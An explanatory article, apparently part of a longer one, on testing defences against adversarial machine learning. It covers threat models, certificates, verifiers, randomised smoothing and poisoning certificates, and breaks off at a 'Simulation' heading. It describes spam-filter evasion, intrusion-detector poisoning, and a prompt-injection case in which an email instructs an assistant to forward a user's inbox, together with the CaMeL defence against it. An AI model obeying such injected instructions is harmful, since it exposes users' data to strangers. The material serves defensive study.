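# Testing defences against adversarial machine learning: proofs, simulated attacks and experiments on real systems

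## Attacks, defences and three ways of testing them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A spam filter learns from old emails which new ones to block, and a face-recognition lock learns from photographs who to let in. Someone who would gain from a mistake by either system can try to cause one. Researchers first studied such attacks in spam filtering and network security in the 2000s, moved on to image recognition in the 2010s, and now study language models as well. A defence is any change to a model, its training or the software around it that is meant to make such attacks fail.

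It is hard to tell whether a defence makes attacks fail. An evaluator can try to prove that no attack of a given kind succeeds, compute attacks and run them against the model, or have somebody attack the real system. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and readers easily confuse them, partly because researchers have never agreed on what to call them.

### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

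In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters the input but not the model. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017, first published in a journal in 2014) examine a spam filter that judges emails by their words in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. The spammer adds words that are common in legitimate mail and misspells words that are common in spam. Every spam email in the test got through once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the filter.

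In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker alters the model's training data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli's example is an intrusion detector that models normal network traffic and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Its operators retrain it from time to time on fresh traffic, which they assume is legitimate. An attacker can therefore send harmless packets with the same byte statistics as a planned intrusion. The detector learns to treat that pattern as normal, and the attacker later carries out the real intrusion.

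In a *prompt injection* attack, the attacker places an instruction in outside text that a language model will read. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant receives the user's request and the email as one stream of words, so it may follow the stranger's instruction as though it came from the user. Like evasion, prompt injection happens after training. But the attacker usually wants an action rather than a wrong label, and there is no obvious limit on how much of the text the attacker may write.

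### The threat model

No defence stops every attack, so a claim about a defence needs a *threat model*, a description of the goal, knowledge and capability of the attacker the defence should resist. Biggio and colleagues give a checklist for each of the three.

- The goal includes what the attacker wants to violate (getting forbidden items past the system, making it useless to honest users, or extracting confidential information) and how selective the attacker is, from one particular email to any spam at all.
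- Knowledge may extend to the training data, the features that the model uses, the learning algorithm, the parameters it arrived at, and the feedback that the running system gives.
- Capability fixes whether the attacker can touch the training data or only the inputs in operation, how many items the attacker controls, and which features of an item can change and by how much.

In the spam example the goal is to get as much spam as possible past the filter. The attacker knows the features and the weights exactly, cannot touch the training data, and can add or obscure any words in a spam email up to a maximum number, n_max. With that much settled, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Write xᵢ = 1 if word i occurs in the email and xᵢ = 0 if it does not. The filter computes a score

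g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and lets the email through when g(x) is below zero. The attacker looks for the altered email x′ with the lowest score, subject to the condition that x′ differs from x in at most n_max words. All the emails that satisfy the condition make up the *perturbation set* of x: every altered version of the input that the threat model lets the attacker submit.

The problem is easy to solve exactly for this filter. The attacker goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, adds each missing word whose weight is negative, obscures each present word whose weight is positive, and stops after n_max changes.

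The example also shows why calling a filter "robust" is uninformative by itself. A filter may work when an attacker changes five words but fail when the attacker changes fifty. Biggio and colleagues therefore repeat the test with increasing values of n_max and plot the decline, which is much more informative for a designer than a single number.

How much knowledge to grant the attacker is partly a matter of judgement. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, note that evaluators often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. An evaluator who assumes less knowledge will report a higher level of security, but that security depends on information staying secret, and it may leak.

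### Why ordinary test accuracy does not help

The usual way to evaluate a model is to train it on part of the collected data and measure how often it is right on the rest. This assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the data in operation will follow the same distribution as the collected data. The assumption is close enough to true for many purposes, but it fails when someone chooses inputs to make the model go wrong.

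Biggio and colleagues put the point in a formula. Take one class of inputs, say spam, and let a be the share of it that an attacker manipulates. What the filter meets in operation is then a mixture:

p(x) = (1 − a) · p_collected(x) + a · p_attack(x)

Held-back data come only from p_collected. In the spam example, the attacker rewrites every spam email, so a = 1 and p_collected, on which the designer measured the filter's success against spam, has a weight of zero. The filter can therefore score highly on held-back data and still fail completely against the attacker. Ordinary accuracy gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

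Two of their cases show that a designer who relies on tests without an attack can go badly wrong. In one, they trained eight spam filters, using two learning methods and four vocabularies of between 1,000 and 20,000 words. Without an attack, the eight performed about equally well, so a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and one filter (logistic regression with the largest vocabulary) beat the others at every value of n_max.

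The intrusion detector is a worse case, because a designer who chose by ordinary accuracy would have picked the more vulnerable version. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the detector fits its training examples. The close-fitting setting did slightly better on clean data. It did worse than the looser setting once malicious packets made up about 1% of the training set, whereas the looser setting's performance hardly dropped until they passed 30%.

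### Proof, simulation and experiment

If held-out data is not enough to test a defence, the evaluator has to account for the attacker in some way. From here on, three terms have fixed meanings.

In *analytical evaluation*, the evaluator derives a statement about every attack in a threat model, by proof or by sound computation. In *simulation*, the evaluator computes attacks and runs them against a model, on stored data or in a simulated environment. In an *experiment*, the evaluator tests the deployed system or a physical copy of it, or lets independent people attack it.

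Other authors define these categories differently, which affects how their figures should be read. In *A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks Against Machine Learning*, Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues (2019) sorted 66 papers on attacks by whether their authors had evaluated the attacks analytically, in simulation or experimentally. They counted 63 experimental papers and 29 analytical ones, with many papers in both groups, and one that used simulation. Their tables mark only 62 as experimental, because one paper from 2006 has no mark in any of the three categories. Only three papers relied on analysis alone. The simulation paper, a study by Liu, Chawla and others of a game between a classifier and its adversary, also used the other two approaches.

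The descriptions of the individual papers suggest that the field relied more on simulation than on tests of real systems, although these counts seem to show the opposite. Pitropakis and colleagues name the three approaches without defining them, and in practice they count as experimental any work that measured an attack on a realistic dataset. Many of the papers did this, often with a standard collection of handwritten digits. Biggio, Fumera and Roli run similar tests on stored emails and network packets, but call them simulations throughout. Their paper is among the 66, and the survey marks it as analytical and experimental but not as simulation.

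The survey therefore puts a study of physically altered road signs, by Evtimov and others, in the same column as attacks carried out entirely on a computer. Under the definitions above, the road-sign study would count as an experiment wherever a camera photographed a real altered sign, and most of the column would move to simulation. The survey dates from 2019 and covers attacks rather than defences, so its counts are weak evidence about current practice, but they do show that the label on an evaluation is a poor guide to what the evaluator did.

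Some cases fall near the border. The table places the common ones.

| Test | Counts as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on stored images | Simulation | The images may be photographs of real streets, but the evaluator alters a file, and no camera ever sees the alteration. |
| Driving software in a simulator | Simulation | The software may be the version in the car. The road, the light and the sensor readings are still somebody's model of them. |
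| A hardware test bench | Experiment, for the parts on the bench | If the evaluator feeds frames in behind the camera, the test covers the physical computer and only simulates the camera. |
| Queries to a live service | Experiment | The target is the deployed system with all its filters and limits, even if a program wrote the queries. |

What decides the matter is the thing under attack. How realistic the data look has no bearing on it.

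A third case from Biggio and colleagues shows that the same problem can be tested by experiment or by simulation. They examined a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. The standard test of such a system is a laborious experiment, which involves making fake faces and fingers and presenting them to the sensors. Biggio and colleagues instead simulated a perfect fake by replacing the impostor's matching score for one trait in the stored data with the genuine user's score. At a setting where the designer would expect to admit one impostor in a thousand, the simulated system admitted 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

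That is strong evidence against the common belief that an impostor must fake both traits to get in. It is weaker evidence about how well a gelatine finger would work on a real scanner, and the authors concede that their assumption may be too pessimistic. But the simulation needed very few resources, and they learned from it where the danger was.

### The ISO division

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), technical report TR 24029-1 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, instead divides methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods apply mathematical measures to specified datasets and give reproducible results. Formal methods prove a mathematical property over a whole domain of inputs. Empirical methods rely on experimentation, observation and expert judgement, and repeating them may give different results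 because they include subjective assessment.

Formal methods correspond well to analytical evaluation. Statistical and empirical methods do not match simulation and experiment, because ISO/IEC distinguish them by reproducibility, and the tester chooses between a real-world experiment and a simulation only later, when carrying out the plan. A scripted attack on a physical test bench with automatic scoring is an experiment here, but ISO/IEC would class it as a statistical method. ISO/IEC list benchmarking and field trials as empirical methods, but benchmarking would mostly count as simulation here.

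ISO/IEC define robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, including hardware failure, a change of domain and malicious attacks. Their basic statistical test measures performance on a reference dataset and then on a dataset that represents the changed circumstances, and the system passes if the drop is small. This is sensible for fog or a worn lens. With an attacker, the problem of stationarity returns, because the second dataset is as fixed as the first, and an attacker who learns how the system handles it will send different inputs.

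ISO/IEC warn that the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance. They add in the second part of this series of standards (ISO/IEC, 2023) that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

### What a proof, a successful attack and a failed attack establish

A model is robust at an input x if it gives the right answer for *every* x′ in the perturbation set of x. Demonstrating and proving differ because a claim of this form is easy to refute but hard to establish.

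A *certificate* is a proof that one input is robust, meaning that the model's output for it stays correct, or at least unchanged, over the whole perturbation set. A verifier is a program that searches for certificates. It is *sound* if every input it certifies is robust, and *complete* if it certifies every robust input. Many verifiers are sound but not complete, so an input without a certificate may still be robust.

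One successful attack refutes the claim for that input. The attacker can find the altered version by any method, as long as it lies in the perturbation set.

A failed attack does not by itself prove that a defence works. There may be no harmful input to find, but the attacker may also have run out of *attack budget*, meaning the queries, computation, time or human effort allowed. The evaluator may have used a *static test set*, a fixed collection of attacks assembled without reference to this defence, when an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence, would have worked. Many attacks also use the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, to search for harmful inputs. A defence can make those gradients useless without removing any harmful inputs, which is called *gradient masking*. Later attackers have broken many defences that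 had survived their developers' own tests.

Three measures follow, all of them shares of the same test set. *Robust accuracy* is the true share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed attack, and usually nobody knows it. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which the evaluator also has a certificate. *Accuracy under attack* is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks tried. They stand in a fixed order:

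certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If the verifier is sound, every input that counts towards certified accuracy is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. An input that withstands every allowed attack also withstands the ones the evaluator tried, so robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack.

Suppose a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 unmodified test images. A verifier certifies 500 of these, and the evaluator's attacks find misclassified versions of another 250. Certified accuracy is then 50% and accuracy under attack is 65%. Robust accuracy lies between the two, and the gap consists of the 150 images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked. A better verifier can raise the lower figure and a better attack can reduce the upper one, without any change to the model.

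Evaluators often instead report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Counted by image, the rate here is 250 out of the 900 that the model had labelled correctly, or about 28%. If the attacker made ten attempts on each of the 900 images and succeeded only once on each of the 250, the rate per attempt would be under 3%, with the same model and attacks.

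The order holds only if all three figures refer to the same inputs, the same model and the same perturbation set. If an evaluator certifies a model against tiny changes to each pixel and then attacks it with changes eight times as large, the accuracy under attack may well be lower than the certified accuracy. Both figures can still be correct, because they measure robustness to changes of different sizes. If everything matches and the order still fails, the verifier or the attack code contains a mistake, so comparing the figures is an easy way to check both.

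A failed attack proves that an input is robust when the attack always finds the best permitted change. The spammer's procedure from the beginning of this section does this for the email. If it fails, every other change of up to n_max words fails too, so the failure amounts to a certificate. For that simple filter, the three accuracies are therefore equal.

This helps explain a remark in Biggio, Corona and colleagues' paper that seems to contradict the inequality. They write that assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge lets the evaluator compute a *lower* bound on performance under attack. They mean that less informed attackers would do less damage, which is true if the fully informed attacker makes the best possible use of the knowledge. The attacker does so against the simple spam filter. For the more complicated classifiers in the same paper, they search for attacks by gradient descent,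 which can get stuck before it reaches the most damaging input. If it does, the measured accuracy is an upper bound.

The same reasoning applies to poisoning if we replace the set of altered inputs with a set of altered training collections, such as all those in which the attacker supplies at most 1% of the examples. It also applies in principle to prompt injection, but the perturbation set may be every text that fits into an email. Evaluators there usually have only the right-hand side of the inequality, which records the attacks that somebody thought to try.

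## Analytical evaluation: what a proof of robustness establishes

A perturbation set usually has far too many members for a verifier to check one at a time, so the verifier has to bound the model's behaviour over all of them at once. Precise bounds take a lot of computation, and bounds that are quicker to compute are often too loose to prove robustness.

For most certificates, the perturbation set is a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance of the original. The evaluator has to choose a measure of distance, called a norm, and Chen and Liu (2022) list the usual ones in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, such as the brightness of a pixel. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which combines all the changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of features changed, which n_max capped for the spammer.

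A radius must be stated with its norm, because the same change to an image has different sizes under different norms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 of the brightness range moves the image an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.03, but an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

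h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's margin is h₁ + h₂ − 0.9, and its answer is correct as long as the margin is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.2), the hidden units are 0.4 and 0.8, so the margin is 0.3. An attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε. How large can ε be before some permitted change reduces the margin to zero?

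*Interval bound propagation* answers this by carrying a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one layer at a time.

1. x₁ lies between 0.6 − ε and 0.6 + ε, and x₂ lies between 0.2 − ε and 0.2 + ε.
2. So x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 2ε, and x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.8 − 2ε.
3. ReLU leaves both lower bounds unchanged while they are positive, so the margin is at least (0.4 − 2ε) + (0.8 − 2ε) − 0.9 = 0.3 − 4ε.

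This is positive for every ε below 0.075, so the method certifies the input up to that radius.

The true limit is twice as large. While both hidden units are positive, x₂ cancels out of their sum, and the margin is 2x₁ − 0.9. Its lowest value is 0.3 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.15. The interval method gives a smaller limit because it works out the worst case for each unit separately. The first unit is lowest when x₂ is as high as possible and the second when x₂ is as low as possible, which can't both be true of the same input.

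The method is sound, because its bound is never higher than the true minimum. It is not complete, because at ε = 0.1 the bound is −0.1 and the verifier can only return "unknown", although the network is robust. At ε = 0.2 the verifier also returns "unknown", but there the network does fail, for example at (0.4, 0.2). An "unknown" result alone therefore does not show whether the network is fragile or the bound is just too loose.

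In a deep network, the slack builds up from layer to layer, and the bounds become too loose to be useful for most ordinarily trained models. Developers therefore often use *certified training*, which adjusts the weights so that the bounds stay tight. This restricts what the network can learn and usually reduces its accuracy on unmodified inputs.

The proof concerns only whether the answer changes, so if the network starts with the wrong class, the same arithmetic certifies the wrong class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, points out that no current method can certify correctness on a new input, because that would require already knowing the right answer. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by using test inputs with known labels.

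### How branch-and-bound closes the gap

An evaluator who gets "unknown" can split the perturbation set into pieces and bound each piece separately. At ε = 0.09, the interval bound for the small network is −0.06. Splitting the range of x₂, which runs from 0.11 to 0.29, at its midpoint raises the bound to 0.03 on each half, so both halves, and therefore the whole set, are safe.

With k equal pieces, the bound becomes 0.3 − 2ε − 2ε/k. Two pieces certify the input up to 0.1 and four pieces up to 0.12. The number of pieces the verifier needs grows as ε approaches the true limit, from 15 at ε = 0.14 to 150 at ε = 0.149.

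*Branch-and-bound* does this systematically. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole set, discards the set if the bound is positive, and otherwise splits it and repeats on the parts. It also searches for an actual input with a negative margin, which would disprove robustness. With suitable splits and unlimited time, the method is complete.

Splitting the input is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore mostly split on the hidden units. A ReLU is *stable* if its input keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set, in which case it acts as a linear function and loses no precision. In the small network both units are stable up to ε = 0.2, so a verifier that carries formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network, instead of intervals, would account for the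 cancellation and get the exact limit of 0.15 without splitting.

In outline, leading verifiers enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and, if the resulting bound is too loose, split the unit into a positive and a negative case. But n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so 30 can produce more than a billion. On some networks, good bounds eliminate most combinations early, but this is not guaranteed. As Brau and colleagues note, Katz and others proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist.

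The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Li and Nguyen built a program called Relusplitter that rewrites a network to have more unstable units without changing its output for any input. The new network has the same robust accuracy but is harder to verify, so its certified accuracy may well be lower.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

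*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six image classifiers that Kaulen built with certified training. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. Kaulen ran the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm.

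| Dataset | Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

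CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, which is tiny by current standards. It is also the usual choice. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses it with the same radii on these two datasets.

The last column matters for the comparison between models, because some of the images that timed out may be robust. If the verifier settled all the others, robust accuracy at 2/255 is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the ordinary network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it could be the more robust of the two, and a faster verifier might show this.

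Trying to resolve the timeouts would take a lot of extra computing power. The six models produced 2,994 of them, which used nearly 35 days of running time without giving an answer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran complete verification on a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each machine, for images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

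These results are strong for ReLU networks but not the best in every setting. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, described below, have long done better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Certified accuracy at that radius remains far below the best accuracy under attack, which Brau and colleagues put at 74% on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from a different, much larger model that was trained on 300 million generated images and has no certificates. The 35% and 74% are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the same model's robust accuracy.

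The competition tests verifiers, whereas the table above is about models. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools again combined branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

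Some formerly hard problems have become routine. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Checking a single property once took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 tasks on an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of them let the attacker change only one pixel. The number of parameters evidently does not determine whether a proof is feasible.

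Other tasks are still out of reach.

- The organisers drew 60 tasks from the six classifiers in the table, deliberately including many that had been slow or had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38, and no other tool settled more than 33.
- On two small vision transformers with two or three layers and clean accuracy of about 60%, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would hardly expose a faulty verifier.
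- For traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, no tool proved robustness in any of 45 cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

None of these shares is a certified accuracy. Benchmark designers often remove the images that a simple method can certify. A tool that solves 80% of the remaining tasks may therefore have certified a much larger or smaller share of the original test set.

The text benchmark safeNLP illustrates how much what a proof establishes depends on the set it covers. Each set is a box built from generated rewordings of a sentence. A language model turns each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and the box is the smallest one that contains all the lists. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and refuted it for the other 662. A proof covers all the generated rewordings,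 but not a new one that lands outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

For all these verifiers, the guarantee covers every point in a stated region around one specific input. It assumes that the real attacker stays inside the region, that the arithmetic is exact, and that the verifier has no bugs.

### Lipschitz certificates

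An evaluator who knows an upper bound on the network's sensitivity can get a certificate with much less computation. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L · d. If the margin function is L-Lipschitz and the margin is m, no change to the input smaller than m/L can bring the margin to zero.

In the small network, the margin changes fastest along x₁, at a rate of 2, so L = 2. The certified ℓ2 radius at (0.6, 0.2) is therefore 0.3/2 = 0.15, which is exact in this case.

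L is hard to find for a deep network. The usual method is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. In the ℓ2 norm, each of the small network's two layers has a constant of √2, and the product is 2, so the method loses nothing. In the ℓ∞ norm, each layer has a constant of 2, and the product is 4. The certificate shrinks to 0.3/4 = 0.075, the same value that interval bounds gave, because both methods assume that every layer reaches its worst case at the same time.

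*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that the product can be very loose in ordinary networks but is tight when the weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. (The first layer of the small network rotates its input by 45 degrees and then scales it uniformly.) Developers therefore build networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz by construction, and train them to produce large margins.

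With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. The ℓ2 certificate is this gap divided by (√2 · L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores. The factor of √2 allows for the highest score falling while the second-highest rises.

A large margin does not establish robustness without the bound on sensitivity. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for that image, so it was guaranteed to withstand a change more than three times as large.

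Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes only one ordinary run of the network, without a search that could time out. This speed allowed Hu and colleagues to train certifiable networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-sized photographs. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

This approach does not work for current language models. The attention layers in a transformer, which decide how much weight each part of the input gets, multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so their sensitivity has no upper limit. Researchers have built substitutes whose sensitivity is limited, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

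A Lipschitz certificate holds for every input within the computed radius, measured in the norm used to compute L. It is valid only if L is a true upper bound, because an underestimate would make every certified radius too large.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify a classifier without analysing its layers. They repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the input, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, run the network on each noisy copy, and return the class it predicts most often. The original network is the *base classifier* and the voting procedure is the *smoothed classifier*.

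Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier returns the top class under the noise. If p is greater than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

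The formula comes from a worst case. When an attacker shifts the input, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Of all base classifiers that give the top class 90% of the votes at the original input, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28σ away from the input. A shift of 0.64 moves the centre of the cloud onto that boundary, and the top class's vote drops to 50%.

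The argument holds for every possible base classifier, including transformers and convolutional networks. It is also an unusual kind of Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(probability of a class under noise) is always (1/σ)-Lipschitz, however erratic the base classifier is.

The formula is somewhat conservative because it assigns all the remaining votes to the runner-up. If the evaluator can also show that no other class has a probability above q, the radius increases to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In the example, q = 0.05 would raise the radius from 0.64 to 0.73.

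Nobody can compute the true probability for a real network, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. The evaluator therefore uses a lower confidence bound on that probability as p, rather than the observed share of votes. Cohen and colleagues typically used 100,000 copies per image and allowed an error probability of 0.1%. At that error level, about 90.3% of 100,000 votes must agree to support p = 0.9, compared with about 93% of 1,000 votes.

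The sampling error has several consequences for the guarantee.

- The 0.1% is not the share of attacks that get through. It is the chance that an unlucky sample made p too high, in which case the stated radius may be wrong. If the sample was not misleading, the radius holds against every attack inside it.
- The error applies to each image separately. In a test on 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be false on average.
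- The size of the sample limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies agree, the largest radius the evaluator can claim at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. With 100,000 copies it is 1.91. Each further increase in the radius takes many more copies.
- The theorem concerns the exact vote, but a deployed system also takes a finite sample whenever it classifies an input. When the vote is close, it may return another class or have to abstain.

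More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) evaluates a hybrid method that uses smoothing noise. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 44.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and clean accuracy of up to 85.4%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy is 32.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and clean accuracy is up to 72.3%. The clean figures may come from a lower noise level than the certified ones. On CIFAR-10, doubling the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 left certified accuracy unchanged at a radius of 0.75 but raised it from 8.5% to 12.5% at a radius of 2.

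Smoothing's 44.3% can't be ranked against the roughly 35% that the classifiers in the table reach at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because the two figures cover different sets of changes and neither set contains the other. An ℓ2 distance of 0.75 allows a single number in a CIFAR-10 image to change by three quarters of the brightness range, but allows only about 3.5/255 per number if the change is spread evenly over the image.

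### Certificates against poisoned training data

The proofs so far apply to a network that has already been trained. A proof of robustness to poisoning must cover every network that training could have produced if an attacker had changed some of the training data. Tracing every possible change through training is infeasible for a large network, but a voting scheme makes this unnecessary.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) divides the training data into many groups, trains one model on each group, and lets the models vote. Each example goes into exactly one group, so inserting or deleting one example can affect at most one model. Suppose 100 models cast 70 votes for class A, 20 for class B and 10 for other classes. An attacker who inserts or deletes 24 examples can change at most 24 votes. Even if all of these go from A to B, A still wins by 46 to 44.

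The certificate holds for one test input and for every training set that differs from the developer's by at most 24 insertions and deletions, whatever the inserted examples contain. It assumes that training on the same group always produces the same model. It also assumes that an example's group depends only on the example itself, since otherwise one insertion could move other examples to different groups. If the developer's data are already poisoned with 24 examples or fewer, training on the clean data would have given the same answer.

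However, each model learns from only about 1% of the data and is usually less accurate as a result. The guarantee also covers only 24 examples in a training set of 50,000 images, or about 0.05%, whereas the more vulnerable of Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detectors had problems at 1%.

### Game-theoretic equilibria

Some analytical results concern the choices of attacker and defender rather than the behaviour of any particular network. Suppose a mail provider can run one of two filters on each message. The text filter catches 90% of text spam but 30% of image spam. The image filter catches 40% of text spam and 80% of image spam. If the provider always uses the text filter, spammers will send images and the filter will catch 30% of them. If it always uses the image filter, they will send text and it will catch 40%.

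The provider does better by choosing at random, using the text filter on 40% of messages and the image filter on 60%. It then catches 60% of spam, whichever kind the spammers send. The spammers can prevent it from catching more than 60% by sending equal amounts of both kinds. These two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Real learning problems have far more strategies, and an equilibrium may not exist or may not be unique. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, proved conditions under which a game between a learner and an adversary who alters the data has exactly one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because a learner who plays its strategy from one equilibrium may do badly if the adversary plays its strategy from another.

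An equilibrium result covers every strategy available to either player in the model, including random mixtures. It assumes that the list of strategies is complete and that the payoffs are right. In the spam example, the 60% also depends on four measured catch rates. If spammers invent a third kind of message, or one of the filters catches less than expected, the figure no longer holds. Such a result is therefore better evidence about how to divide resources between known defences than about how robust any of them is.

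### Guarantees about what an agent may do

A ball of altered inputs cannot represent prompt injection, because the attacker may write any text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that restricts what can happen if a language model obeys a malicious instruction, rather than trying to prove that the model will ignore it.

The system is for *agents*, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a calendar. It works in several steps.

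1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. It never reads emails, web pages or other outside text.
2. A second language model reads the outside text and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a date or an address. It cannot use any tools.
3. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It attaches a label to each value that records where the value came from and who may see it.
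4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

In the earlier email summary example, the program fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them and displays the result. Even if the second model follows the stranger's instruction to forward the inbox, the inbox will not be forwarded, because the program has no step that forwards anything and the model has no way to add one.

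A harder case arises when a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can substitute a different address without changing the program. The labels let the interpreter trace the address to an untrusted document, and a suitable policy would stop the email or require the user to confirm it.

The guarantee covers every possible outside text and every possible mistake by the model that reads it, which is a far larger set than any of the balls above. CaMeL can cover this set because the argument depends on a conventional program rather than on how a neural network behaves, and engineers know much better how to check conventional programs.

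The guarantee holds only if the user's own request is honest, the interpreter and the labels are correct, the policies forbid everything harmful, and users read confirmation requests before approving them. The agent also loses some usefulness, because it cannot safely carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the plan itself has to come from untrusted text. The guarantee covers only actions, so a malicious email can still make the second model write a false summary that the user may act on.

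## Simulation: what the evaluator's own attacks establish

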